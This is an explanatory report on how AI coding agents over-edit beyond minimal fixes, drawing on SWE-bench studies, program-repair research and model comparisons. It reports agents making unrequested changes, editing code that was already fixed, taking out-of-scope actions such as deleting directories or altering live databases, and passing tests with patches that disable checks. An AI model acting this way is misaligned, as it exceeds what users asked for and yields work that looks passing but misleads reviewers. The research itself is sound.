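# Why AI agents expand scope instead of making minimal corrective changes

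## What a minimal fix is and how agents exceed it

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads, edits and tests software for a user. When a user asks for one small correction, the agent often does more. It may add checks for cases nobody raised, rewrite code that already worked, leave obsolete code in place, or change files unrelated to the fault. Researchers have measured this mainly in programming, mostly in 2026. Code is easier to study because a fault often has a known correction, so researchers can compare the agent's changes with it line by line and see how far the agent went beyond it.

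Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, give the example of a short Python function with an off-by-one error (a boundary that is wrong by one position). The function comes from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks. Changing one line fixes it, and it then passes all five of the task's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same five tests.

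The 60 lines check that the inputs are valid, convert the data to a fixed numeric type, screen out "not a number" entries (which usually stand for missing values), and recompute a curve at a new set of points. The tests require none of this. A programmer writing the function from scratch might reasonably include some of it, but here only one line was at fault, and somebody has to read all the extra code.

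The task did not require such a large edit. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models that passed the tests every time, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, and the newest releases did not always insert fewer lines than the models they replaced.

### Patches, agents and tests

A patch is the set of lines that someone adds, changes and removes to make a correction. Programmers usually read it as a "diff", which shows a changed line as one line removed and one added. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints several patches. In Django, a web framework, the login code queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username, so the developers inserted two lines that make the function return early. In Astropy, an astronomy library, the code automatically converted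 certain arrays to another type. The developers deleted seven lines, including a comment and a blank line, and added nothing. Fixes like these are called developer patches because a project's human developers wrote and merged them. They are a reference for judging an agent's work, though other correct fixes usually exist.

An agent produces its patch through a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool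 calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds, reads and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again. A passing run is evidence that the fault is gone. Neither company's description of the loop includes a step that checks how much of the edit was necessary.

The same gap exists in the benchmark behind much of the evidence on agents' patches. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) with the project's code as it stood before the developers addressed it. Some tasks turned out to be unfair or impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them. The resulting subset, SWE-bench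 Verified, contains 500 tasks that the company considered sound.

The agent receives the issue text and the code, but not the tests, and submits a patch. The evaluation software applies the patch to the old code and runs two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch fixes the fault. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial repair, a repair that breaks something else and a missing patch all count equally as failures. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves, regardless of the size of its patches.

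Two of the benchmark's known defects matter when judging patch size. One is that its tests can require more than the task description asks for. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the description mentions only one of the three issues that the developers' patch fixed, but the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only what the description asks for fails. The other defect is that models have seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of at least one developer patch from memory, sometimes word for word. A compact, developer-like patch on this benchmark may therefore partly reflect the model's memory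 of the original.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

A minimal patch can be the one with the fewest changed lines or tokens, a token being a single name, number or symbol in the code. It can also be a patch from which nobody can remove any part without making a test fail. Or it can be the patch that changes the program's behaviour least while still doing what the user asked. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, draw much the same distinctions. A small function shows how they come apart:

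```python
def ships_free(total, member):
    return total > 50
```

Suppose the shop wants members to get free delivery on orders of exactly 50 as well, with no change for other customers. Its three tests check that a member's order of 50 ships free, a member's order of 20 does not, and a non-member's order of 60 does. Only the first test currently fails. Replacing the second line of the function with any one of the following lines makes all three pass.

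| New line | Tokens added or changed | Part that could go with all tests still passing | Orders whose outcome changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return total >= 50` | 1 | none | all orders of exactly 50 |
| `return total > 50 or total == 50` | 4 | none | all orders of exactly 50 |
| `return total > 50 or (member and total == 50)` | 8 | `member and` | members' orders of exactly 50 |

By token count, `total >= 50` is easily the smallest fix. Checking for removable parts does not distinguish it from the four-token version, but does count against the longest line, because the tests still pass without `member and`. Yet only the longest line leaves non-members' orders alone, as the shop wanted. If the tests also included a non-member's order of exactly 50, both shorter lines would fail and `member and` would become necessary.

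So the answer depends on the oracle, the researchers' term for whatever decides that a program is acceptable. In practice this is nearly always a set of tests. The answer also depends on what counts as a part. Goel and colleagues remove whole blocks of neighbouring changed lines. By that rule the longest line above is a single block, and the tests fail without it.

The choice between these meanings depends largely on how hard each is to establish. Finding the smallest of all acceptable patches means searching through combinations of edits, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Checking that no single part can be removed takes only one test run per part, although two parts that are each necessary alone might still be removable together. Least change in behaviour is closest to what a user cares about, but it is the hardest to establish because it requires a specification of what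 the program should do, which few projects have.

Tests are an imperfect substitute for that specification. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, generated additional tests for patches that had already passed. The new tests showed that, on average, 29.6% of these patches behaved differently from the developer patch. A difference is not always an error, but when it is, the patch is overfitting, meaning that it passes the available tests but is wrong on behaviour they do not check.

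GPT-5.4's repair of the off-by-one error is not minimal under the first two meanings, because it is far longer than the one-line fix and none of the additions are needed to pass the tests. It probably isn't minimal under the third either, since filtering values and resampling a curve can change results for inputs outside the five tests.

### Four ways of exceeding a request

The off-by-one repair is an example of over-editing, in which a correction works but changes more than the fault requires. Over-editing is the best-measured way that agents exceed a request, and GPT-5.4 is not unusual in doing it. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of models' edits that were necessary. GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed more than 76% of the tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when they were told to debug minimally.

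An agent can also keep old code that a minimal fix would remove. The Astropy fix only deleted code. An agent given the same issue could leave the conversion code in place and add a guard, a condition that makes the program skip it. The program might then behave correctly but contain a block that never runs. Line counts are a poor way to detect this deletion avoidance, because a one-line guard makes a smaller diff than a seven-line deletion.

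Sometimes the right patch is empty, because a bug report may describe a fault that somebody has already repaired. An agent that edits the code anyway shows action bias, the tendency to act when it should do nothing. *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 cases in which the fault has already been repaired. GPT-5.3-Codex, running in OpenAI's own harness, correctly submitted an empty patch in 68.0% of them. Limiting the size of patches would not solve this problem, because any edit in these cases is wrong.

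The last way agents exceed a minimal fix is by taking out-of-scope actions, which are steps the user neither asked for nor authorised. These may leave no trace in the patch. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the terminal, so an agent working on a failing test could delete a directory, install a package or change a record in a live database. Such actions can be harder to reverse than a bad edit. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the old version, but those copies cannot undo changes to remote databases or deployed services.

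### When size matters

In most software projects, another developer reviews a patch before it is merged. The reviewer has to work out what changed, whether each change is safe and how it relates to the original code. This is necessary even when the tests pass, because an unnecessary rewrite can break something the tests do not cover. Goel and colleagues cite older studies of human programmers in which larger changes took longer to review and the size of a change helped predict defects.

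Zhu and colleagues tested directly whether excess editing makes patches harder to review. They showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of patches. Both patches in each pair fixed the same fault and passed all the tests. In 94.8% of the pairs where the developers reached a majority preference, they judged the patch with less excess editing easier to review. The panel was small and the functions were short, but the agreement was strong.

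Extra lines are not always a burden. Many of the additions that Goel and colleagues found in agents' patches were new tests, which a reviewer may well welcome. Many requests also call for broad changes, such as new features or refactorings (reorganisations of code that should leave its behaviour the same), and Zhu and colleagues exclude them from their measurements for that reason. Bug fixes can be large too. The developer patches in the original SWE-bench edit 32.8 lines across 1.7 files on average, and the largest edits 5,888 lines.

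A short request often leaves the intended scope unclear. "Fix the authentication bug", an example in Anthropic's documentation, might require changing one character or making coordinated edits across several files. The agent has to judge from the code how far the fault extends, and too narrow a patch can leave part of it unfixed.

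## What program repair learned about small patches

Researchers were building tools to fix software faults automatically long before language models could program. The early tools in this field, called automated program repair, produced tiny patches that passed the tests but were usually wrong. Researchers have since spent more than a decade studying when a patch that passes the tests is also correct, and whether its size helps predict that.

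### Generate and validate

Many program repair tools use a method called generate-and-validate. The tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It locates the code most likely to be at fault, generates candidate patches there, and keeps any candidate that passes every test.

Take a shop that refunds goods returned within 30 days. It should also refund faulty goods for up to 365 days, but its code ignores that rule:

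```python
def refund(price, days, faulty):
    if days > 30:
        return 0
    return price
```

The function has two tests. In the first, which passes, a customer returns an item with no fault costing 80 after 10 days and should get 80 back. In the second, a customer returns a faulty item costing 80 after 45 days and should also get 80, but the function returns 0. Neither test covers a case where the shop should refuse a refund.

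A tool can look for the fault by comparing the lines that passing and failing tests execute. The Ochiai formula, a standard choice, scores each line as f / √(F × (f + p)), where F is the number of failing tests, f is how many of them execute the line, and p is how many passing tests do. Here `return 0` scores 1, the condition above it scores 0.71 and the last line scores 0, so the tool starts with `return 0`.

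GenProg, the best known of the early tools, generates candidate patches by deleting statements and copying others from elsewhere in the program. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) explains the copying on the grounds that programs repeat themselves, so logic that is wrong in one place is probably right in another. In the refund function, GenProg could replace `return 0` with a copy of `return price`.

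That candidate passes both tests, so it is a plausible patch, meaning one that passes the available tests. It is also an overfitting patch, because the shop now refunds any purchase at any time. It looks like a replacement but has the same effect as deleting the check.

The next table compares that deletion with two other plausible patches. One makes an exception for the exact input in the failing test, and the other corrects the condition.

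| Patch | Tokens added | Tokens removed | Refund for a sound item on day 45 (should be 0) | Refund for a faulty item on day 60 (should be 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the check | 0 | 7 | 80 | 80 |
| `if days > 30 and days != 45:` | 4 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| `if days > (365 if faulty else 30):` | 6 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Only the last patch is correct. But the deletion adds the fewest tokens, and the special case has the fewest additions and removals combined, so a tool that chose the smallest patch by either measure would choose a wrong one.

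A third test, in which a non-faulty item returned on day 45 should get no refund, would reject both wrong patches. It would still accept `if days > 30 and not faulty:`, which adds only three tokens and refunds faulty goods even after ten years. With the extra test, the smallest plausible patch is wrong in fewer cases, but it is still wrong.

### Repair by deletion

In early results, GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in C programs. The reported scores for two related tools, RSRepair and AE, were 24 out of 24 and 54 out of 105. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found that most did not produce the right output on the tests used to accept them. Some of the acceptance scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code, so a patch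 could pass by making the program stop early.

The researchers then checked whether the plausible patches were correct. GenProg correctly fixed 2 of the 105 defects, RSRepair 2 of its 24, and AE 3 of 105. For every patch they called incorrect, the researchers had a test that exposed the error.

Most of the plausible patches had the same effect as deleting a line or block, or inserting an early exit. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Some of the deletions removed security checks and made the program vulnerable to buffer overflows, in which data is written to memory it should not reach.

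Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much the more elaborate searches contributed. Kali deletes a line or block, forces a condition to always be true or false, or inserts a return statement that ends a function early. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3. The corresponding counts were 18 and 2 for GenProg, 10 and 2 for RSRepair, and 27 and 3 for AE.

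When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with tests that ruled out its earlier wrong patches, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that its search space lacked most of the correct patches. Another tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's contained them for only 3 of those 20. GenProg's search also had little to guide it. It favours candidates that pass more tests, but most of these programs failed only one test to begin with, so a partly correct candidate got no credit.

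GenProg's developers had asked why the tool could fix faults with simple patches when human programmers had used complex ones. These findings also showed that, in most cases, the simple patches had not fixed the faults and the complexity of the human patches was necessary.

### Testing patches on tests the tool never saw

Smith and colleagues measured overfitting more systematically. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and an automatic tool generated most of the other from a model solution. The researchers gave a repair tool one set and judged its patches on the other, which the tool had not used.

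GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) often produced patches that passed the first set of tests and broke behaviour that only the second set checked. More thorough tests led to better patches, and tests that a person wrote from the requirements worked better than generated ones. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break further tests as to fix them. The students' own corrections overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. The students were novices working on programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison doesn't extend to professional developers.

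Overfitting also occurs in repair tools that don't use random search. Some tools treat the tests as logical constraints and solve for code that satisfies them. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) reports that Le and colleagues (2018) found that 73% to 81% of patches from such tools overfitted on two sets of small C programs. A solver can satisfy the tests and still produce the wrong program, because the tests leave much of the program's behavior unspecified.

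### How minimality became a criterion

Repair researchers wanted small patches partly because automated search can leave useless edits in a patch. GenProg's patches pick up such edits as it combines and mutates candidates over many rounds, so after finding a successful patch, GenProg trims it using a technique called delta debugging.

Zeller and Hildebrandt described delta debugging in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002) as a way to shrink an input that makes a program fail. The same procedure can shrink a patch. Suppose a patch has eight edits and only the third and seventh matter. The algorithm first tries each half of the patch alone, and the tests fail both times. It then divides the patch into pairs and leaves out one pair at a time. The tests still pass without edits 1 and 2, and then without 5 and 6 as well, so it discards all four. Finally, it tries leaving out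 single edits and discards 4 and 8. Removing either 3 or 7 makes a test fail, so the algorithm stops.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that no single element can be removed. This is the "no removable part" sense of minimal from the previous section. Studies of coding agents now use a similar check to measure how much of a patch was necessary.

Smith and colleagues found that trimming patches in this way did not reduce overfitting, although earlier work had claimed that it did. This makes sense because the trimming relies on the same tests as the search. It removes any code the tests can pass without, which may include code the user needs. It also cannot reject a patch that was wrong from the start. Trimming leaves all three patches to the refund function in place, since undoing any of them makes the second test fail again.

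Another approach is to make patch size part of the search. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury's *DirectFix* (2015) presents a tool that translates the program and its tests into two kinds of logical constraint. Hard constraints require every test to pass, and soft constraints favor keeping each original expression unchanged. A solver satisfies all the hard constraints and as many of the soft ones as it can, which locates the fault and produces a small repair in one step. But a minimal repair can still be wrong if the tests miss cases. In the refund function, for example, changing 30 to 45 passes both tests and leaves everything else alone.

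Other tools generate several plausible patches and rank them by their distance from the original program. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, compared two general measures of distance. Syntactic distance counts the elements of the code that a patch deletes or inserts. Changing `a > b+1` to `c < d+1`, for example, deletes three elements and inserts three, so the distance is 6. Semantic distance concerns what the program does when it runs. It compares the sequence of statements that a test executes before and after the patch:

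distance = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer sequence)

A distance of 0 means the test executes the same statements in the same order. A patch's semantic distance is the average over the existing tests that run the modified code.

Both measures were tested on 139 patches from several Java repair tools, 110 incorrect and 29 correct. No cut-off on either measure separated the two groups well. A syntactic cut-off that excluded 56.3% of the incorrect patches also excluded at least 66.7% of the correct ones, which is worse than discarding patches at random. The semantic measure did somewhat better, excluding 43.3% of the correct patches for the same share of incorrect ones. These percentages are rough because there were only 29 correct patches. The comparison also pools patches for different faults, so a smaller distance might still be a good reason to prefer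 one patch over another for the same fault.

Xiong and colleagues had more success by measuring where behaviour changed as well as how much. A correct patch should barely affect tests that already passed but should change the behaviour of tests that failed. In their data, correct patches changed the behaviour of passing tests by an average distance of 0.02 and failing tests by 0.19, compared with 0.25 and 0.33 for incorrect patches. A filter based on this contrast, with some extra generated tests, excluded the same 56.3% of incorrect patches and no correct ones. However, it rejected 16 of 194 patches by human developers, all of which substantially changed the path the program took through its code.

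### When a small patch is a good bet

Despite this record, there is a reasonable argument for preferring small patches. A program that people already use is mostly right, and much of its correct behaviour has no test. Code that a patch doesn't change usually keeps working, so if two patches pass the same tests, the one that changes less is less likely to break something. Small size is therefore a statistical prior, a reason to favour one patch before examining what either does.

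The argument depends on small edits having small effects, but deletions often have large ones. Xiong and colleagues describe a fault in a Java charting library where drawing a chart with no data caused a crash. Kali's Java version, jKali, inserted a single line that made the drawing function return immediately. The patched program is syntactically close to the original, but the function no longer draws any charts. The tests still passed because they checked only that nothing crashed.

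Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, looked at how often deletion is the right repair. They ran jKali on 1,918 failed builds of open-source Java projects, each with exactly one failing test. It found a plausible patch for 52 of the builds, but only 2 of those had a patch equivalent to the developers' fix.

Of the other 50 patches, 24 passed because the tests did not check the behaviour that the patch removed. In 11 cases the failing test was flaky, meaning it passes or fails unpredictably, and it happened to pass after an irrelevant edit. In 9 the test itself was wrong. One program's developers had changed it to trim spaces from its output without updating the test, and jKali made the test pass by undoing their change. In the remaining 6, the patch stopped the test from reaching its check. One such test examined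 a record's "priority" field only if the field existed, and the patch deleted the line that created it.

Deleting code is sometimes the right fix. The developers fixed 6 of the 52 builds by removing code or reverting an earlier change, and another 19 by changing the tests or their data. jKali went wrong by accepting deletions just because the tests passed. A programmer who deletes code generally has another reason to think it is unwanted, such as the project's history or a description of what it should do.

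Patch size is therefore most useful for choosing between patches that other evidence supports about equally. Small size alone is weak evidence that a patch is correct, and it may be misleading when the correct fix is large.

### Trying to detect overfitting

If neither tests nor size can identify the correct patches, a separate program might. Researchers have built many of these programs, called overfitting detectors. Some look for suspicious patterns in the code, some run additional tests, and some learn from labelled examples. In *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features*, Ye, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 202 features of a patch and its surroundings, such as whether it wraps existing statements in a new condition. On their data, 94.7% of the patches it flagged were overfitting, and it caught 70.0% of all overfitting patches.

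Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, tested whether detectors save developers any work. Many earlier evaluations had used artificial mixtures of patches, sometimes adding human-written ones for balance. This study used only patches that repair tools had produced under equal conditions. The main set contained 819 patches from ten older tools, 129 of them correct. A second set contained 170 patches, 63 of them correct, from RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned for repair.

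They compared each detector with a developer who picks patches at random. If a fault has N plausible patches and K are correct, the probability that n random picks include at least one correct patch is

P = 1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One fault had ten patches, four of them correct. Four random picks find a correct one with probability 92.9%, and five with probability 97.6%, so a developer who wants 95% confidence has to inspect five. For the same fault, the best detector left one patch to inspect, two others left seven, and one rejected every correct patch.

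The older tools had produced at least one correct patch for 45 faults. For 71% to 96% of these, depending on the detector, picking patches at random took no more inspections, at 95% confidence, than using the detector. (Williams and colleagues left a sixth detector out of this comparison because it crashed on about half the patches.) These figures slightly overstate the detectors' weakness, because for 16 of the 45 faults every patch was correct and no detector could have beaten a random choice. Without those faults, the range is 55% to 93% of the remaining 29. The count also assumes that a developer using a detector inspects all the wrongly approved patches before the first correct one.

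Even so, the detectors had serious weaknesses. LLM4PatchCorrect, which asks a language model to classify each patch, recognised 87% of the overfitting patches in the main set but only 45% of the correct ones. Invalidator, which runs extra tests, kept 92% of the correct patches but let through 65% of the overfitting ones. On RepairLLaMA's patches, no detector distinguished the two groups significantly better than chance overall. Detectors also can't help much when a fault has only two or three candidate patches, as many of these faults did.

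Overfitting patches are easier to detect with a correct patch to compare against. Ye and colleagues automatically generated tests from the developers' patches and ran them on 638 patches from repair tools. The tests caught 72% of the patches that analysts had labelled overfitting and wrongly rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. This method is useful for research, but a programmer with a new fault has no developer patch to generate tests from.

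The labels are not entirely reliable either. Three repair tools produced the same patch for one fault. The first tool's developers called it correct, the second's called it overfitting, and the third's could not decide. Independent annotators then judged it overfitting. When Ye and colleagues discussed it with the second and third teams, they all concluded that it was correct.

### The same problem in coding agents

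Unlike the older tools, coding agents on SWE-bench have no access to the tests used to evaluate their patches, so they cannot fit their patches directly to those tests. The older tools' overfitting rates therefore do not necessarily apply to these agents. Tests may still have influenced the underlying model if they were used as a reward during training.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* provides the best direct evidence. It compares how passing patches behave with how the developers' own patches behave. The passing patches came from three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, which had resolved between 53.0% and 62.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Wang, Pradel and Liu first noticed that the benchmark runs only the test files the developers edited for the fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, they found that 7.8% of the passing patches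 had broken something elsewhere.

To find subtler differences, they gave a language model both the agent's patch and the developers' patch and asked for a test that would pass with one and fail with the other. They then examined 77 of the agent patches that these tests distinguished from the developers' patches. In 36 of them, the agent and the developers had made the same change in slightly different ways. In 21, the patches differed because the agent's did something extra, and in only 4 because the agent had left something out. In the other 16, the two patches had no change in common.

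Additions thus caused different behaviour about five times as often as omissions did. Most of the additions (13 of 21) handled extra situations, such as special inputs or additional safety checks. The rest changed logic that the developers had left alone. Qi and colleagues found nearly the reverse in 2015, when the typical plausible patch removed functionality.

One of the additions in the study had much the same effect as a deletion. In SymPy, creating a point on a plane with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The developers corrected the condition that tests for imaginary numbers. CodeStory left the faulty condition in place and wrapped it in `if evaluate:`. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the check no longer runs when evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts coordinates that really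 are imaginary. The first patch to the refund function disabled the 30-day limit in much the same way.

Wang and colleagues inspected all 77 patches and judged 22 to be definitely wrong, 8 of them because of faulty additions. One patch to Django fixed the reported fault but also repeated a neighbouring line unnecessarily, which put duplicate entries in a list. From this sample, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, enough to inflate the agents' scores by roughly six percentage points. The 11% rate is far below the overfitting rates of the older tools, though the faults, languages and methods of judging all differ. The agents also date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may have a different rate.

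Only 4 of the 77 patches were definitely correct. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining 51 were correct. One of these let users save a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib to a file, as requested in the issue, but the reloaded figure no longer had a link to its drawing surface, which the developers' version kept. The issue did not mention this link, and nothing else in the project showed whether users needed it.

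## Extra edits where the smallest fix is known

It is hard to tell whether a patch to a real project is too large, because nobody knows how small a correct one could have been. Researchers avoid this problem by breaking working code themselves, so they know in advance that undoing the damage is a very small repair.

Zhu and colleagues broke 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench by making one or two changes to each from a fixed list, such as swapping `<` for `<=`, shifting a number by one or inserting `not` into a condition. They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. The functions average about 10 executable lines, and the longest has 34. Half of the repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

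Each model received the broken function, a description of the task and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." It answered in a single reply, with no tools, so the results describe language models rather than full coding agents. The wording may also have encouraged larger edits, because a model could read "complete" as a request to add code.

### Excess edit distance

The main measure starts from the distance between two versions of a function. This is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. If d is this distance, then

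excess edit distance = d(model's output, faulty code) − d(reference fix, faulty code)

Suppose a function should return the average of a list of prices, but it multiplies where it should divide:

```python
return sum(prices) * len(prices)
```

The reference fix changes `*` to `/`. The line has 10 tokens, so the distance is 1/10, or 0.10. A model might instead return this:

```python
if not prices:
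    return 0
return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

This version has 16 tokens and differs from the faulty line by six insertions and one substitution. The distance is 7/16, or about 0.44, and the excess is about 0.34.

The score depends heavily on the length of the function. The benchmark's functions average 110 tokens, and the same edit in a function of that length would have an excess of only about 0.05. An excess of zero means the model changed as much code as the reference fix, though not necessarily the same code.

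The extra check in this example has some justification, since the function would otherwise crash on an empty list. But whoever calls the function may rely on that crash to notice that prices are missing. After the patch, they get an average of 0 instead.

Zhu and colleagues also measured added cognitive complexity, which is the score of the model's fix minus the score of the reference fix on a scale of how hard code is to follow. The software company SonarSource devised the scale, and Campbell explains it in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*. A function gains a point for each structure that breaks its top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop or an `if`, and further points when these structures are nested. Campbell compares two short methods with the same number of execution paths, a flat list of cases that scores 1 and a set of nested loops that scores 7. The empty-list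 check above adds 1. Under the rules in LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, the documentation of a code-checking tool, a second `if` inside the first would add 2 more.

Excess edit distance matches developers' judgements better than added complexity does. In decided pairs, the three developers preferred to review the patch with less excess edit distance 94.8% of the time, and judged it more faithful to the original code 96.9% of the time. Their choices matched the patch with less added complexity 72.7% of the time for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness, where guessing would match about half the time.

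A high excess score can also come from a valid fix that differs from the reference. To see how often this happens, one annotator inspected 100 passing repairs with high scores, without knowing which model had written them. Of these, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Of the 96 clear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits.

### Results by model

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 settings, each a combination of a model and a reasoning level. On average, the models repaired 81.5% of the functions, with an excess of 0.195. The table shows a selection, mostly newer models. Its last column gives the excess when the model reasons at length before answering. For GPT-5, the other columns come from its minimal reasoning setting.

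| Model | Functions repaired | Excess edit distance | Added complexity | Excess with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.079 | 0.31 | 0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% | 0.101 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.8% | 0.109 | 0.14 | 0.100 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.115 | 0.11 | 0.097 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.36 | 0.145 |
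| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 0.36 | 0.149 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 1.22 | 0.265 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 1.56 | 0.395 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 0.397 | 2.88 | 0.438 |

If the models only inserted code, Opus 4.7's score corresponds to about 8 unneeded tokens in a function of average length, and GPT-5.5's to nearly 50. OpenAI's newer models edited less than its older ones, but still far more than Anthropic's models.

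Zhu and colleagues stress that a model can repair most functions and still over-edit, as GPT-5.5 does. In their results, though, the models that edited least also tended to repair the most functions, perhaps partly because rewriting working code gives a model more chances to break it.

Individual repairs also vary widely around the averages. In a larger analysis, five models repaired 2,000 broken versions of the same 400 functions, producing 8,195 repairs that passed the tests. Only about a third of these were no larger than the reference fix. A quarter had an excess above 0.3, but just 6.5% reached 0.5 or more.

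Reasoning had no consistent effect on excess. Among the models in the table, it lowered excess for six, raised it for four and left it unchanged for GPT-5.5, whose added complexity still rose from 0.79 to 1.02. Larger models did not reliably have less excess either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), the bigger models generally repaired more functions, but excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion to 0.127 at 32 billion.

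### What triggers extra edits, and what models add

In the larger analysis, the excess was largest for errors in slice bounds, which select part of a list (0.353), followed by errors in list indexing (0.244) and reversed sort orders (0.239). It was about 0.21 for wrong comparisons, inverted conditions and faulty edge-case checks. Inverted conditions led to the most added complexity.

Models repaired 87.4% of the slice errors, the highest rate for any error type in the comparison, so difficulty does not explain this pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these faults are ambiguous, and that models add a safety check because a wrong index can look like a missing one. The slice figure needs some caution because it probably comes from a small number of functions. Only 3 of the 400 main tasks contain a slice error.

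To see what the models were adding, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label the 530 repairs that had an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could receive several labels.

| Type of extra edit | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation: extra validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 had to correct one condition, and also added JSON parsing and checks for non-finite numbers |
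| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again in a different way | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple fruit count with dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift: changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved CPU measurements as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion: unrequested plotting or reporting features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added scatter points, mean lines, a legend and a grid to a plot |
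| Dependency fallback: backup resources or hardcoded data | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a built-in list of common words in case the usual one was missing |

GPT-5.5 had written 213 of the 530 repairs itself. Without them, the share with defensive additions falls to 53.0% and the share with data-flow rewrites rises to 69.7%. This implies that about 81% of GPT-5.5's extreme repairs contained defensive additions, a higher share than in the other models' extreme repairs.

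Contract drift is the most worrying type for a user because these patches passed every test and still changed what the function does. It is also the hardest to label, and five models that independently labelled a sample of 500 repairs agreed least about it.

### Counting the necessary lines

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* takes a different approach and counts lines. Language models write its faults, because simple operator swaps had proved too easy. In a pilot, leading models had fixed at least 90% of such faults, and at least 90% of their edits had been necessary. The main set contains 5,751 programs, each with one to four single-line faults, and uses two measures:

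precision = lines needed for the faults that the model fixed / all lines that the model changed

recall = faults that the model fixed / all faults in the program

If a program has two one-line faults and a model fixes both but changes eight lines, its recall is 100% but its precision is 2/8, or 25%. To check whether the model fixed a particular fault, the evaluation software combines the model's edit for that fault with the reference fixes for the others and runs the tests. A model can also get credit for up to two extra lines per fault if its fix needs them to pass.

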